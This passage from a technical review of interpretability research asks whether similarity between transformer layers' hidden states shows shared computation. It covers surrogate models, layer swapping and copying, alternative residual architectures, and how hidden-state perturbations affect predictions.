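$$\mathbb{E}_x\left\lVert f_\ell(x)-\big(B_k^{(n_k)}\circ\dots\circ B_1^{(n_1)}\big)(x)\right\rVert_F\le\varepsilon$$

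Here $B_j^{(n_j)}$ means that block $B_j$ runs $n_j$ times with the same weights. The $n_j$ add up to $\ell$, and $k$ is much smaller than $\ell$. The condition applies to every layer, so a model that reached the right output by a different path would not satisfy it.

To test the hypothesis, they first had to decide where one block ends and the next begins. Their method, which they call max-cut, gives each run of $n$ layers from $i$ to $j$ the average similarity within it:

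$$a(i,j)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{p=i}^{j}\sum_{q=i}^{j}S_{pq}$$

where $S$ is the layer similarity matrix. It then finds the division with the highest total. For a single block, the best score for the first $j$ layers is $D(1,j)=a(1,j)$. For $t$ blocks, the method tries every position $i$ for the last boundary and keeps the best:

$$D(t,j)=\max_i\big[D(t-1,i)+a(i+1,j)\big]$$

Once it has the score for all $L$ layers and $k$ blocks, it traces the choices backwards to recover the boundaries.

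Max-cut always returns the number of blocks that the user asked for, even if the matrix has none. On a 12-layer version of the coin-toss network, with blocks of at least two layers, it would put the first ten layers in one block and the last two in the other. On DINOv2 ViT-B, a 12-layer image model trained without labels, it put the first seven layers in one block and the last five in the other. So the DINOv2 matrix probably contains more than the smooth rise in similarity that unrelated updates would produce.

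### Training the shared blocks

Jacobs and colleagues then trained a surrogate for DINOv2, called Raptor, with one block of weights per phase. They first trained each block separately, phasing out teacher forcing in favor of autoregressive training. In teacher forcing, the block receives DINOv2's true state after one layer and learns to predict the state after the next. In autoregressive training, it receives its own previous prediction, as it will when the surrogate runs alone. They then joined the blocks and trained them together on their own predictions.

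They evaluated the surrogates with linear probes, which are simple linear models fitted to the final states.

| Model | Image classification (accuracy) | Segmentation (overlap with the correct regions) | Depth estimation (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B (the original) | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
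| DINOv2 ViT-S (a smaller model) | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

A surrogate with two blocks keeps 96% of the original model's classification accuracy, and one with three blocks keeps 98%. The surrogates do worse on tasks that need detail about each part of the image. The two-block surrogate keeps only 83% of the segmentation score, and even the four-block surrogate does worse than ViT-S on both segmentation and depth.

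The classification result still shows that a block with shared weights can approximately reproduce the states of several successive layers, but not that the original layers share a mechanism. The best reason to doubt that they do is that Raptor reconstructed the states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. The layers of an untrained network have independent random weights, so they have learned no common operation for the surrogate to capture.

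The training results also suggest that the layers within a block compute different mappings. With teacher forcing alone, a surrogate with three blocks reached an accuracy of only 3.9%. If the layers within a block had computed nearly the same mapping, a single block should have learned it from their true inputs and outputs, and running that block repeatedly should have worked. Adding autoregressive training raised accuracy to 72.7%, but it also lets a block learn to correct its own errors, which the original layers never had to do. The final surrogate may therefore reproduce the original path of hidden states using a different computation.

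Raptor's blocks also vary slightly from step to step, because a small network uses the layer number to rescale each coordinate of the outputs of attention, the MLP and the whole block. This rescaling raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2%. Most of Raptor's success therefore doesn't depend on it, but the best version applies a somewhat different mapping at every layer.

### Do the boundaries matter?

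If the blocks in the matrix correspond to shared computation, surrogates with those boundaries should work better than surrogates with other boundaries. Jacobs and colleagues tested this on a 12-layer classifier that was 90.7% accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They compared the max-cut division with ten random contiguous divisions and ten random divisions in which a block's layers didn't have to be neighbours. The max-cut surrogates often outperformed the random ones by more than one standard deviation.

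This is modest support. There are only 11 ways to split 12 layers into two contiguous blocks, so in the two-block case the ten contiguous alternatives could be all the remaining splits. If the accuracies were roughly normally distributed, about one random division in six would also be more than one standard deviation above the average.

Jacobs and colleagues also changed DINOv2 itself, replacing one, two or three of its layers with copies of other layers. Accuracy held up when each copy came from the same block as the layer it replaced, but collapsed when it came from a different block. This is better evidence about the original layers than the surrogate is, because it involves no further training.

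However, layers in the same block are also closer together. When DINOv2 is divided into blocks of seven and five layers, two different layers from the same block are 2.5 layers apart on average, and two layers from different blocks are 6 apart. If layers become less interchangeable with distance, copies from another block would do more harm even if the boundary did not matter. A fairer comparison would hold the distance fixed, for example by testing whether layer 8 is a worse substitute for layer 7 than layer 6 is.

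Jacobs and colleagues also trained vision transformers with stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training. More skipping made the layers' states more similar and the surrogate's reconstruction more accurate. But similar states are easier to reproduce whatever the layers do. If all layers had the same state, a block that leaves its input unchanged would reproduce them perfectly.

The inference that layers with similar states perform similar operations has already influenced model design. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Loop to Look Better*, treat a bright block in a CKA matrix as adjacent layers "with aligned transformations". They ran such a block up to four times in the image encoders of four vision-language models, and average benchmark scores improved in all four, by up to 4.6%. But they also trained 10 to 15 million parameters, some of which adjust the layers depending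 on the pass and the user's question. For a block to be run again, its first layer must be able to use the block's output, but the layers inside don't need to resemble one another.

### Copying and reordering layers in language models

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the clearest early tests on language models. The middle layers of Llama 2 7B had hidden states with high cosine similarity, but when more and more of these layers were replaced with copies of the centre layer, performance quickly fell to the level of guessing. This did more damage than any other change tested, and far more than skipping the same layers. The middle layers therefore do not all compute the same mapping, since replacing them with copies would then have changed nothing.

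We would expect this difference between repeating and skipping if the layers' updates point in different directions. Suppose ten layers add updates of length 1 at right angles to one another. Skipping all ten leaves an error of length $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If we replace them with ten copies of one layer, and each copy makes the same update, the result contains that update ten times and lacks the other nine, so the error has length 9.5. In practice, the copies' updates would change as the state changed, but Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that the states drifted apart as the centre layer repeated, and that their variance rose sharply in the last two layers.

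Changing the order of the middle layers hurt performance less than skipping them, and a random order did better than a full reversal. Reordering hurt performance more on mathematics and abstract reasoning than on questions about everyday situations. Pythia 6.9B was less robust to reordering than Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

They also ran the middle layers in parallel, giving each the same input and averaging the outputs. This worked better than skipping the layers but worse than reversing their order. In one arithmetic problem, the altered model set up the right calculation but computed 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Feeding the average back through the same layers several times improved performance, and the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers.

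Sun, Pickett and colleagues had expected repetition to help because some layers might contribute only after others had prepared the input. There is a simpler explanation. Averaging the outputs of $M$ layers gives

$$h+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}u_i$$

so each pass adds only a fraction $1/M$ of the total update. It takes about $M$ passes to restore the full amount, which would explain the proportionality even if no layer prepared anything for another.

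Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, swapped neighbouring layers and removed single layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original's prediction accuracy, except that changing the first layer was catastrophic. In the middle layers, swapping two layers did less harm than removing one. Lad and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning their order makes no difference.

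That conclusion is reasonable, but it is about the order of the layers, not whether they do the same work. If each update is a tenth as long as the state, and a layer's update changes roughly in proportion to the change in its input, swapping two layers alters each of their updates by about 10%, while removing a layer loses its entire update. We would therefore expect swapping to do less damage than removal, even when the layers do quite different things.

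Garcia's measurements allow a rough comparison between replacing a layer with a copy of its neighbour and removing it. For a well-calibrated model, the average rise in loss after a change equals the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, so the change in perplexity after removal can be converted to a KL divergence. The table numbers layers from zero, as Garcia does, and gives the worse result of the two copying directions.

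| Model | Removal (rise in loss) | Copying between neighbours (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.050 for layer 5 | 0.036 for layers 4 and 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.088 for layer 11 | 0.005 for layers 11 and 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.07 for layers 17 and 18 together | at least 0.10 for every neighbouring pair |

In Qwen3-8B, overwriting a layer with its neighbour seems to do more harm than removing both, as in the repetition experiment on Llama 2. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing a layer with a copy of its neighbour works far better than removing it, which suggests that layers 11 and 12 make similar updates. But this pair had the lowest distance of the 31 neighbouring pairs, and Garcia measured copying and removal on different texts.

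The GPT-2 figure needs independent confirmation. Garcia gives 0.036 as the larger of the values for the two directions but about 0.001 as their average. The average of two non-negative numbers must be at least half the larger one, which here is 0.018.

Interchange gave lower distances than replacement for every pair Garcia tested, and the gap widened over the course of training in two Pythia models. Training apparently makes neighbouring layers harder to substitute for one another than to reorder. CKA was a poor way to choose which layers to remove from Qwen3-8B. Removing the layer chosen by CKA raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by interchange and 6.6% for one chosen at random.

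Order matters more in some models. Gong and colleagues tested this on their transformer for tabular data, where average accuracy over 60 datasets fell from 0.806 to 0.650 when they shuffled the layers and to 0.682 when they reversed them. They conclude that the layers form an ordered sequence of distinct transformations. The result supports this, because shuffling identical layers would have had no effect.

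### Hyper-connections and attention residuals

If geometry indicates how differently layers work, architectures whose states differ more from layer to layer should also be more sensitive to changes in their layers. We can test this with the ten architectures in *DepthBench*, because Wang and colleagues trained them all at about 400 million parameters on the same data. The ten include Pre-LN, designs that change the normalisation, such as Sandwich-LN and LayerNorm Scaling, and designs that change how layers receive earlier results.

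In hyper-connections (HC), the columns of $H_{l-1}$ are the four residual streams before sublayer $l$, and the rule is

$$H_l=H_{l-1}A_l+F_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(H_{l-1}\alpha_l)\big)\beta_l^\top$$

The weights $\alpha_l$ combine the streams into one input for the sublayer, $\beta_l$ distributes the sublayer's output over the streams, and the matrix $A_l$ mixes the old streams. All three depend partly on the input.

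Attention residuals (AttnRes) do away with the running sum. In the full version, each sublayer receives a weighted average of the embedding $v_0$ and the outputs $v_1,\dots,v_{l-1}$ of all earlier sublayers:

$$h_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}p_{l,i}\,v_i,\qquad p_{l,i}=\mathrm{softmax}_i\big(w_l\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)$$

where $w_l$ is a learned vector. A sublayer can therefore retrieve an early result directly, without everything that other layers added later.

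Wang and colleagues measured the angular distances between layers in nine of the ten designs. They left out DeepNorm because it became unstable at the learning rate they used for these measurements. In Pre-LN and the designs with altered normalisation, states became broadly similar with depth. In HC and AttnRes, the distances were larger and changed irregularly from layer to layer.

Part of this contrast comes from how the state is defined. For HC, it was all four streams joined into one vector. Suppose two streams hold (1, 0) and (0, 1), the others are zero, and a layer swaps the two. The joined vector turns by 90 degrees, but the sum of the streams stays the same. HC makes its final prediction from that sum, and Wang and colleagues used it for the logit lens. In AttnRes, each state is a new weighted average, so a change in the weights can turn it sharply even if the last sublayer produced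 very little. Neighbouring AttnRes states also lack the similarity that a running sum creates.

An architecture can itself create blocks in a matrix of angular distances, as a variant called Block AttnRes does. It adds up sublayer outputs as usual but saves the sum at eight fixed points, and each sublayer reads a mixture of the saved sums, the embedding and the current sum. Angular distances were small between layers that fell between the same two save points and jumped when a save point separated them. In the 32-layer model, the first eight layers gave almost no weight to the current sum and kept rereading the embedding. Their inputs were therefore nearly identical, but this isn't evidence that their mappings were alike.

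### Comparing the angles with interventions

Wang and colleagues then compared the designs on two scores. The causal score $C$ measures how much skipping one layer changes a later layer's update, and the permutation score measures the relative change in loss from swapping two layers. They counted only pairs within the last three quarters of the network to keep the first few layers from dominating. The table gives the share of pairs in the 32-layer models that scored above the thresholds.

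| Design | Causal score above 0.45 | Permutation score above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | about 1% | about 8% |
| HC | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full AttnRes | about 16% | about 46% |

Across these designs, models with larger and more irregular angles are more sensitive to having layers skipped or swapped. mHC, a constrained version of HC, also fits this pattern, since its angles were less irregular than HC's and swapping its layers did less harm. It limits the mixing matrices to approximate averages, and repeated averaging makes the streams more alike.

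The thresholds make Pre-LN layers look more interchangeable than they are. The 32-layer Pre-LN model had a loss of 2.78, so a permutation score at the 0.15 threshold means that loss rose by 0.42 and perplexity by about 50%. A swap that raised perplexity by 40% would still fall below the threshold. The causal figures also depend on few pairs, since a 32-layer model has only about 300 late pairs and 1% of them is about three.

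Wang and colleagues interpret the low scores under Pre-LN as a sign that many late layers make small refinements that can partly substitute for one another. The small causal scores do suggest that late layers depend little on one another. But layers that don't depend on one another's updates can be swapped with little effect even if they do different things, so the permutation scores don't show that one layer could replace another. Copying late layers over their neighbours would test that.

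High permutation scores are also ambiguous. At the start of training, each HC sublayer reads only one of the four streams, and the assignment repeats every two layers. If training preserves some of this arrangement, moving a layer by an odd number of positions could make it read the wrong stream. In AttnRes, moving a layer changes which earlier outputs it can retrieve. Either effect could make a swap harmful even if the two layers' attention and MLP weights computed similar functions.

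The learning rate also affects the angles and the scores. Wang and colleagues used the same rate for all the angular maps, although LayerNorm Scaling worked best at a rate five times higher, and they show that LayerNorm Scaling's results change with the rate. The comparison may also not extend fully to larger models. At 1.6 billion parameters, Full AttnRes still improved when they made the model deeper and narrower, but HC no longer clearly did.

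Training models of different depths revealed a difference between Pre-LN and HC that removing single layers had not. When Wang and colleagues doubled the layers from 16 to 32 and narrowed them to keep the parameter count about the same, the loss rose from 2.759 to 2.782 under Pre-LN but fell from 2.729 to 2.699 under HC. In HC, the added layers therefore lowered the loss more than the narrowing raised it, although the model could do without most of them individually.

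## Does the same shift have the same effect? Evidence from perturbing hidden states

Removing or swapping a layer changes the hidden state, but the layer's weights determine how far and in which direction. In a perturbation experiment, researchers choose the change. They add a vector of known length to one hidden state, or turn the state by a known angle, then run the remaining layers as usual and measure how far the prediction moves. Shifts of equal length can move the prediction by different amounts, and so can turns through equal angles, even when the changes are very small and made at the same layer. A layer's effect on the output therefore can't be determined from the Euclidean shift across it or from the cosine between the states before and after it.

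### The effect of a small shift

Suppose a shift $\delta$ of a hidden state changes the logit of token $k$ by $\varepsilon_k$, and let $p_k$ be the token's probability before the shift. The KL divergence between the old prediction $p$ and the new prediction $p'$ is exactly

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\log\sum_k p_k e^{\varepsilon_k}-\sum_k p_k\varepsilon_k$$

When the changes are small, the terms proportional to $\varepsilon_k$ cancel. What remains is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability:

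$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\approx\frac12\Big[\sum_k p_k\varepsilon_k^2-\Big(\sum_k p_k\varepsilon_k\Big)^2\Big]$$

A small shift changes the logits by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the state. Substituting $J\delta$ for the logit changes gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\approx\frac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,\qquad G=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J$$

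$J$ describes how the remaining layers pass the shift on to the logits, and the matrix in the middle is the curvature of the softmax. We call $\sqrt{\delta^\top G\,\delta}$ the output-weighted distance. Although $G$ contains only first derivatives of the network, it gives the exact curvature of the KL divergence at zero shift. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains that the terms with the network's second derivatives are multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero there because the divergence is at its minimum.

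Take a state with two coordinates to which the output is sensitive in different degrees:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.0004\end{pmatrix}$$

A shift of 0.1 along the first coordinate gives a KL divergence of $\frac12\times4\times0.01=0.02$. A shift of the same length along the second gives 0.000002, which is 10,000 times smaller. The second shift would have to be 100 times as long to have the same effect as the first. If the state has length 10 and points along a third coordinate, both 0.1 shifts turn it by 0.57 degrees, so the cosine doesn't distinguish them either.

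Part of this inequality comes from the softmax. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) rewrites the variance as a sum over pairs of tokens:

$$\frac12\sum_{k<m}p_kp_m(\varepsilon_k-\varepsilon_m)^2$$

Each pair of tokens is weighted by the product of their probabilities, so only pairs of likely tokens matter much. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 0.5 each. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.005. The same logit changes to two tokens that each have a probability of one in a million give a KL divergence of 0.00000001.

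Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, report that $G$ is far from uniform in GPT-2 Small, and they tested whether it is useful for larger shifts. They looked for shifts that make a model prefer one verb form to another, such as "runs" to "run", while changing the relative probabilities of all other tokens as little as possible. They computed directions with $G$, then with the same method using the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. For the same change in verb preference, the directions computed with the identity matrix disturbed the other tokens more, by median factors of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small and, at early and middle layers, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. These factors are far below 10,000 because both methods start from a direction that already takes the later layers into account, but they are still good evidence that $G$ contains information about real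 shifts that length does not.

### Larger shifts and stable regions

The formula with $G$ can fail badly for large shifts, because the curvature changes along the way. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives an exact version. If $\varepsilon$ is the vector of logit changes and $p(t)$ is the prediction after a fraction $t$ of the change,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\int_0^1(1-t)\,\varepsilon^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p(t))-p(t)p(t)^\top\big)\varepsilon\,dt$$

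The approximation keeps the curvature at its starting value. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 99.99% and token B the rest, and a shift raises B's logit by 20. The approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.02, but the true value is 10.8. The curvature is tiny at the start, where the model is nearly certain, and peaks when A and B are equally likely. If the model starts evenly split, the approximation gives 50 for the same shift, but the true value is 9.3. These errors come from the softmax alone, before accounting for how the layers change the shift.

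In 2024, several small teams began to map what happens between these extremes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last token's states after the first layer for two texts, $A$ and $B$. They replaced the first state with

$$A+\alpha(B-A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the state after the last layer moved. They did this for 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

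Along the path, the output typically hardly changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. In untrained models the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The jump became steeper during training and was steeper in larger models. So in a trained model, a step in the middle of the path can change the output far more than a step of the same length at the start. Two states on either side of a boundary between regions may also be closer together than two states in the same region.

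The regions seem to follow the model's predictions. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the curve for "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very" had flat stretches and a jump. The curve for "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" was nearly straight, which Janiak and colleagues take as a sign that both states lie in one region. They tested only three pairs of each kind this way, though a larger analysis also linked similar texts to less abrupt changes. The contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. The researchers also saw stable regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

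In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the flat stretches, or plateaus, in GPT-2 Large. Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm, but that version was fine-tuned from the ordinary one and may have inherited them. The Jacobians of the MLPs were largest at the jump, which fits the local formula because it means that $G$ is small on the plateau and large at the jump.

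The effect of a shift also depends on how many layers come after it, because plateaus build up layer by layer. The growth of the residual stream is a separate reason for caution when comparing layers, because it means a shift of fixed length changes the hidden state's direction less at later layers.

### Random, real and learned directions in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had earlier rotated hidden states of GPT-2 Small without changing their length. When they rotated the state of a real text towards random states, the KL divergence hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random state with the same mean and covariance as real ones, it rose immediately. Shao and colleagues call a layer idle below 18 degrees, but even a rotation of more than twice that angle can have almost no effect on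 the prediction.

Turning towards another real state changed the prediction earlier than turning towards a random one. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured this difference with straight shifts. They also built artificial states with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope these directions, called SAE features, correspond to the concepts a model uses. The table gives the length of shift at which the last layer's state changed fastest, for 1,000 shifts of each kind.

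| Shift towards | Mean length | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| another real state | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| SAE features matched for frequency and for their angles to one another | 21.7 | 6.4 |
| SAE features matched for frequency only | 24.8 | 6.6 |
| a random state with the mean and covariance of real states | 26.2 | 5.1 |

The means differ by up to 27%, but the lengths also vary a lot within each row, partly because the targets are at different distances. Giglemiani and colleagues found that a target's distance can move the jump.

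In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) then found a flaw in the comparison between real and random targets. Moving from a state $x$ toward a target $y$ also removes part of $x$, because the direction is $y-x$. They instead used the difference between two other states, $y_1-y_2$, and averaged the KL divergence over about 2 million tokens. Shifts that removed part of the original state had larger effects than shifts that did not. Without this removal, differences between real states had almost the same average effect as differences between random states with matching covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report saying he is less confident in its result about directions. The plateaus around real states don't depend on that result, because the comparison that revealed them used only random directions.

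Both kinds of difference still had a larger effect than isotropic shifts, which are equally likely to point in any direction. This is what we would expect if the model relies mostly on directions in which its states actually vary. For isotropic shifts of length $s$ in $d$ dimensions, the average of the local formula is

$$\frac{s^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}\,G$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,G$ is the sum of $G$'s diagonal entries. If one of 768 directions has a weight of 4 and the others have 0.0004, a random shift of length 0.1 gives an average KL divergence of 0.000028. A shift along the sensitive direction gives 0.02, about 700 times as much. An isotropic shift is therefore a weak baseline, because it spreads most of its length over directions that hardly matter.

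### Errors of equal length

SAE errors are a well-known example of shifts of the same size having different effects. An SAE's approximation of a state always contains some error. In an early 2024 experiment on GPT-2 Small, replacing states with their SAE approximations changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, by average KL divergence, as moving the states the same distance in random directions. This was puzzling because SAEs are usually trained to make the error small, on the assumption that a smaller error does less harm.

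Lee and Heimersheim also found that isotropic shifts changed the predictions less than SAE errors of the same length. But at layer 6, shifts along the differences between hidden states changed them about as much as the SAE errors did. At other layers, these shifts generally matched the SAE errors more closely than isotropic shifts did, but how closely varied considerably. The SAE errors therefore probably seemed unusually harmful largely because the isotropic shifts were unusually harmless, although this doesn't explain the variation between layers.

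*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm can be predicted linearly from the original state. We shouldn't expect an error with this much structure to behave like an isotropic shift, although being predictable doesn't by itself make it harmful.

"End-to-end" SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of minimising the length of the error. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs' errors are long but have little effect on predictions. When they extended the errors further in the same direction, the KL divergence stayed low until a length of about 50, then rose sharply. Training had apparently put the errors in directions where the model has a wide plateau. The model could therefore work better with one SAE's approximations than with another's, even if they are further from the original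 states.

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) added isotropic shifts to GPT-2's activations and measured how well a shift's length predicts the change in loss. The correlation was generally weak, and the effect of a shift varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss predicted the change better, especially for small shifts and at later layers.

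I would not treat the factor of 1,000 as a measure of how unequal the directions are. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that comes next, so a shift can raise or lower it. The effects of small random shifts are therefore spread around zero, and about 8% of them will be less than a tenth of the typical size even if the network is completely regular. The KL divergence doesn't have this problem, because it can't be negative and adds up changes in the probabilities of all tokens.

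### The angle that breaks the plateau

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, re-examined which directions are special, using newer models and better controls. They start from a theory of how networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. The features have to overlap slightly, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. To compute with such features, a network would have to suppress this noise while still responding to real features. It should therefore respond less to mixtures of features than to single ones.

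The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest turn of a hidden state that changes a later state by more than a set threshold. The experiment turned the last token's state after an early layer, kept its length constant and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the smaller of the two maximum changes.

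They repeated this for mixtures of the two directions. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles for the single directions, and $\alpha$ the angle for a mixture with proportions $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1$$

If $p=2$, the angles trace an ellipse, as they would if the response depended on a quadratic form such as $\delta^\top G\,\delta$. If $p>2$, mixtures have to turn the state further than the ellipse predicts. For an even mixture, the sine of the angle is larger by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$. The table's last column gives this excess, calculated from the mean exponent.

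| Direction in Gemma-2-9B | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Extra turn for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: average difference between texts that differ in one concept, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Features of an SAE | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO: directions optimised for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Average difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
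| Directions in which states vary most (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The exponent for contrastive directions also stayed above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It stayed above 2 when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the type of text, and when they measured the response by KL divergence. It fell steadily towards 2 as they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones. The researchers conclude that models treat these directions preferentially, which is consistent with error correction that recognises individual features.

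The randomly paired differences are averages of real states, just like the contrastive directions, so the comparison is convincing evidence that something about the concepts matters. The evidence for error correction is weaker. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus might reflect a general robustness that models learn in training, or a tendency to pull unusual states back towards the usual ones. The departure from an ellipse is also small, though they argue that imperfect directions would lower the exponent. A toy network with known features supports this, with an exponent of 3 to 3.4 for the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

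The fit scales each direction by its own plateau-breaking angle, so the exponents don't show which directions have the strongest effect. In a footnote, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that responses measured by KL divergence differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions, so they had to abandon a common threshold. This spread matters more than the exponents for comparing layers, because a turn through the same angle can have a negligible effect in one direction and a large effect in another.

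### Weighing a layer's update by its effect

Cosine similarity and Euclidean shift weight all directions equally, except that cosine similarity ignores changes along the direction of the state itself. But a long update can have little effect if it lies in directions that the rest of the network hardly uses, and a short one can change the prediction. Tanvir and Zhong (2026) similarly point out in *Fisher-IRG* that a direction in which states vary a lot may reflect only differences in wording, while one in which they vary little may strongly affect the prediction.

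It seems natural to replace the length of the update with its output-weighted length, $\sqrt{u_l^\top G\,u_l}$, where $G$ is the matrix for the state after layer $l$. Half the square of this length approximates the KL divergence that skipping the layer would cause. This length also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) notes that changing coordinates by an invertible matrix $A$ changes $G$ to $A^{-\top}GA^{-1}$. This exactly compensates for the change in the update, but the update's Euclidean length and its angle to the state can both change.

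However, an update is often too large for the approximation. An update at right angles to the state and a third as long turns it by 18 degrees, and the curvature may be quite different before and after the turn. If both states lie on one plateau, $G$ will correctly predict a small effect, but if a boundary lies between them, $G$ may predict almost no effect even when the model's prediction changes completely. $G$ also differs from token to token, and the version above covers only the prediction at the token's own position, not the effect the state can have on later tokens through attention.

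The weighted length also saves little computation for a single layer. Calculating $J u_l$ requires passing the update through all the remaining layers, which takes about as much computation as skipping the layer and running them. Skipping the layer gives the actual effect, whatever the size of the update. $G$ is more useful for searching through many possible directions, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues did, though they needed an approximation for the models with 8 billion parameters because calculating $J$ in full took too much computation.

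### Averages over natural inputs

One defense of the simple measures is that nobody compares layers using the worst possible shift. A layer similarity matrix averages over thousands of tokens, and trained layers make updates that point in many directions at once. Suppose every layer puts 1% of its update's squared length into the direction with weight 4 and the rest into directions with weight 0.0004. An update of length 0.1 then gives a KL divergence of about 0.0002, and doubling the length quadruples the divergence. In this case length ranks the layers correctly by effect, even though the directions are as unequal as before.

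Some evidence supports this reply. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, random differences with the right covariance had nearly the same average effect as real ones, so the typical effect of a shift depended little on the finer details of its direction. In the individual curves they examined, it was less clear that either kind of difference had a larger effect than isotropic shifts. The local formula also implies that effects vary more at individual states than in averages over many tokens. At a single state, the effects of isotropic shifts of equal length have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$ times their mean, where $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of $G$'s eigenvalues, an effective number of sensitive directions. This is 20% of the mean when $\gamma=50$ and 141% when $\gamma=1$.

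But averaging doesn't remove a difference that persists across tokens. Suppose two layers make equally long updates, but one consistently puts 10% of its squared length into the sensitive direction and the other puts in 1%. The first layer's average effect will be about ten times as large, however many tokens we include. The reply therefore depends on whether this share is similar across layers. We could test that by comparing the plain and output-weighted lengths of the updates on ordinary text.

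The theorem by Hinostroza and colleagues about small but crucial layers concerns the worst case, so it can't settle this. Their experiments on trained models are more relevant because they also averaged over natural inputs. If the share were nearly constant among middle layers, we would expect cosine to predict the damage from removing them better than it did. The results suggest that the defence works much better for broad contrasts, such as choosing layers to prune by cosine instead of at random, than for ranking middle layers.

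## Networks with the same function and different geometry

Two networks can give the same output for every input even though the distances and angles between their hidden states differ. The simplest example has two layers and no non-linear function. It turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $h=W_1x$ and then into the output $W_2h$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, and replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The output stays the same, because

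$$W_2Q^{-1}QW_1x=W_2W_1x$$

but the hidden state is now $Qh$.

Suppose both original matrices are the identity, so the network returns its input, and let

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Hidden state without $Q$ | Hidden state with $Q$ | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |

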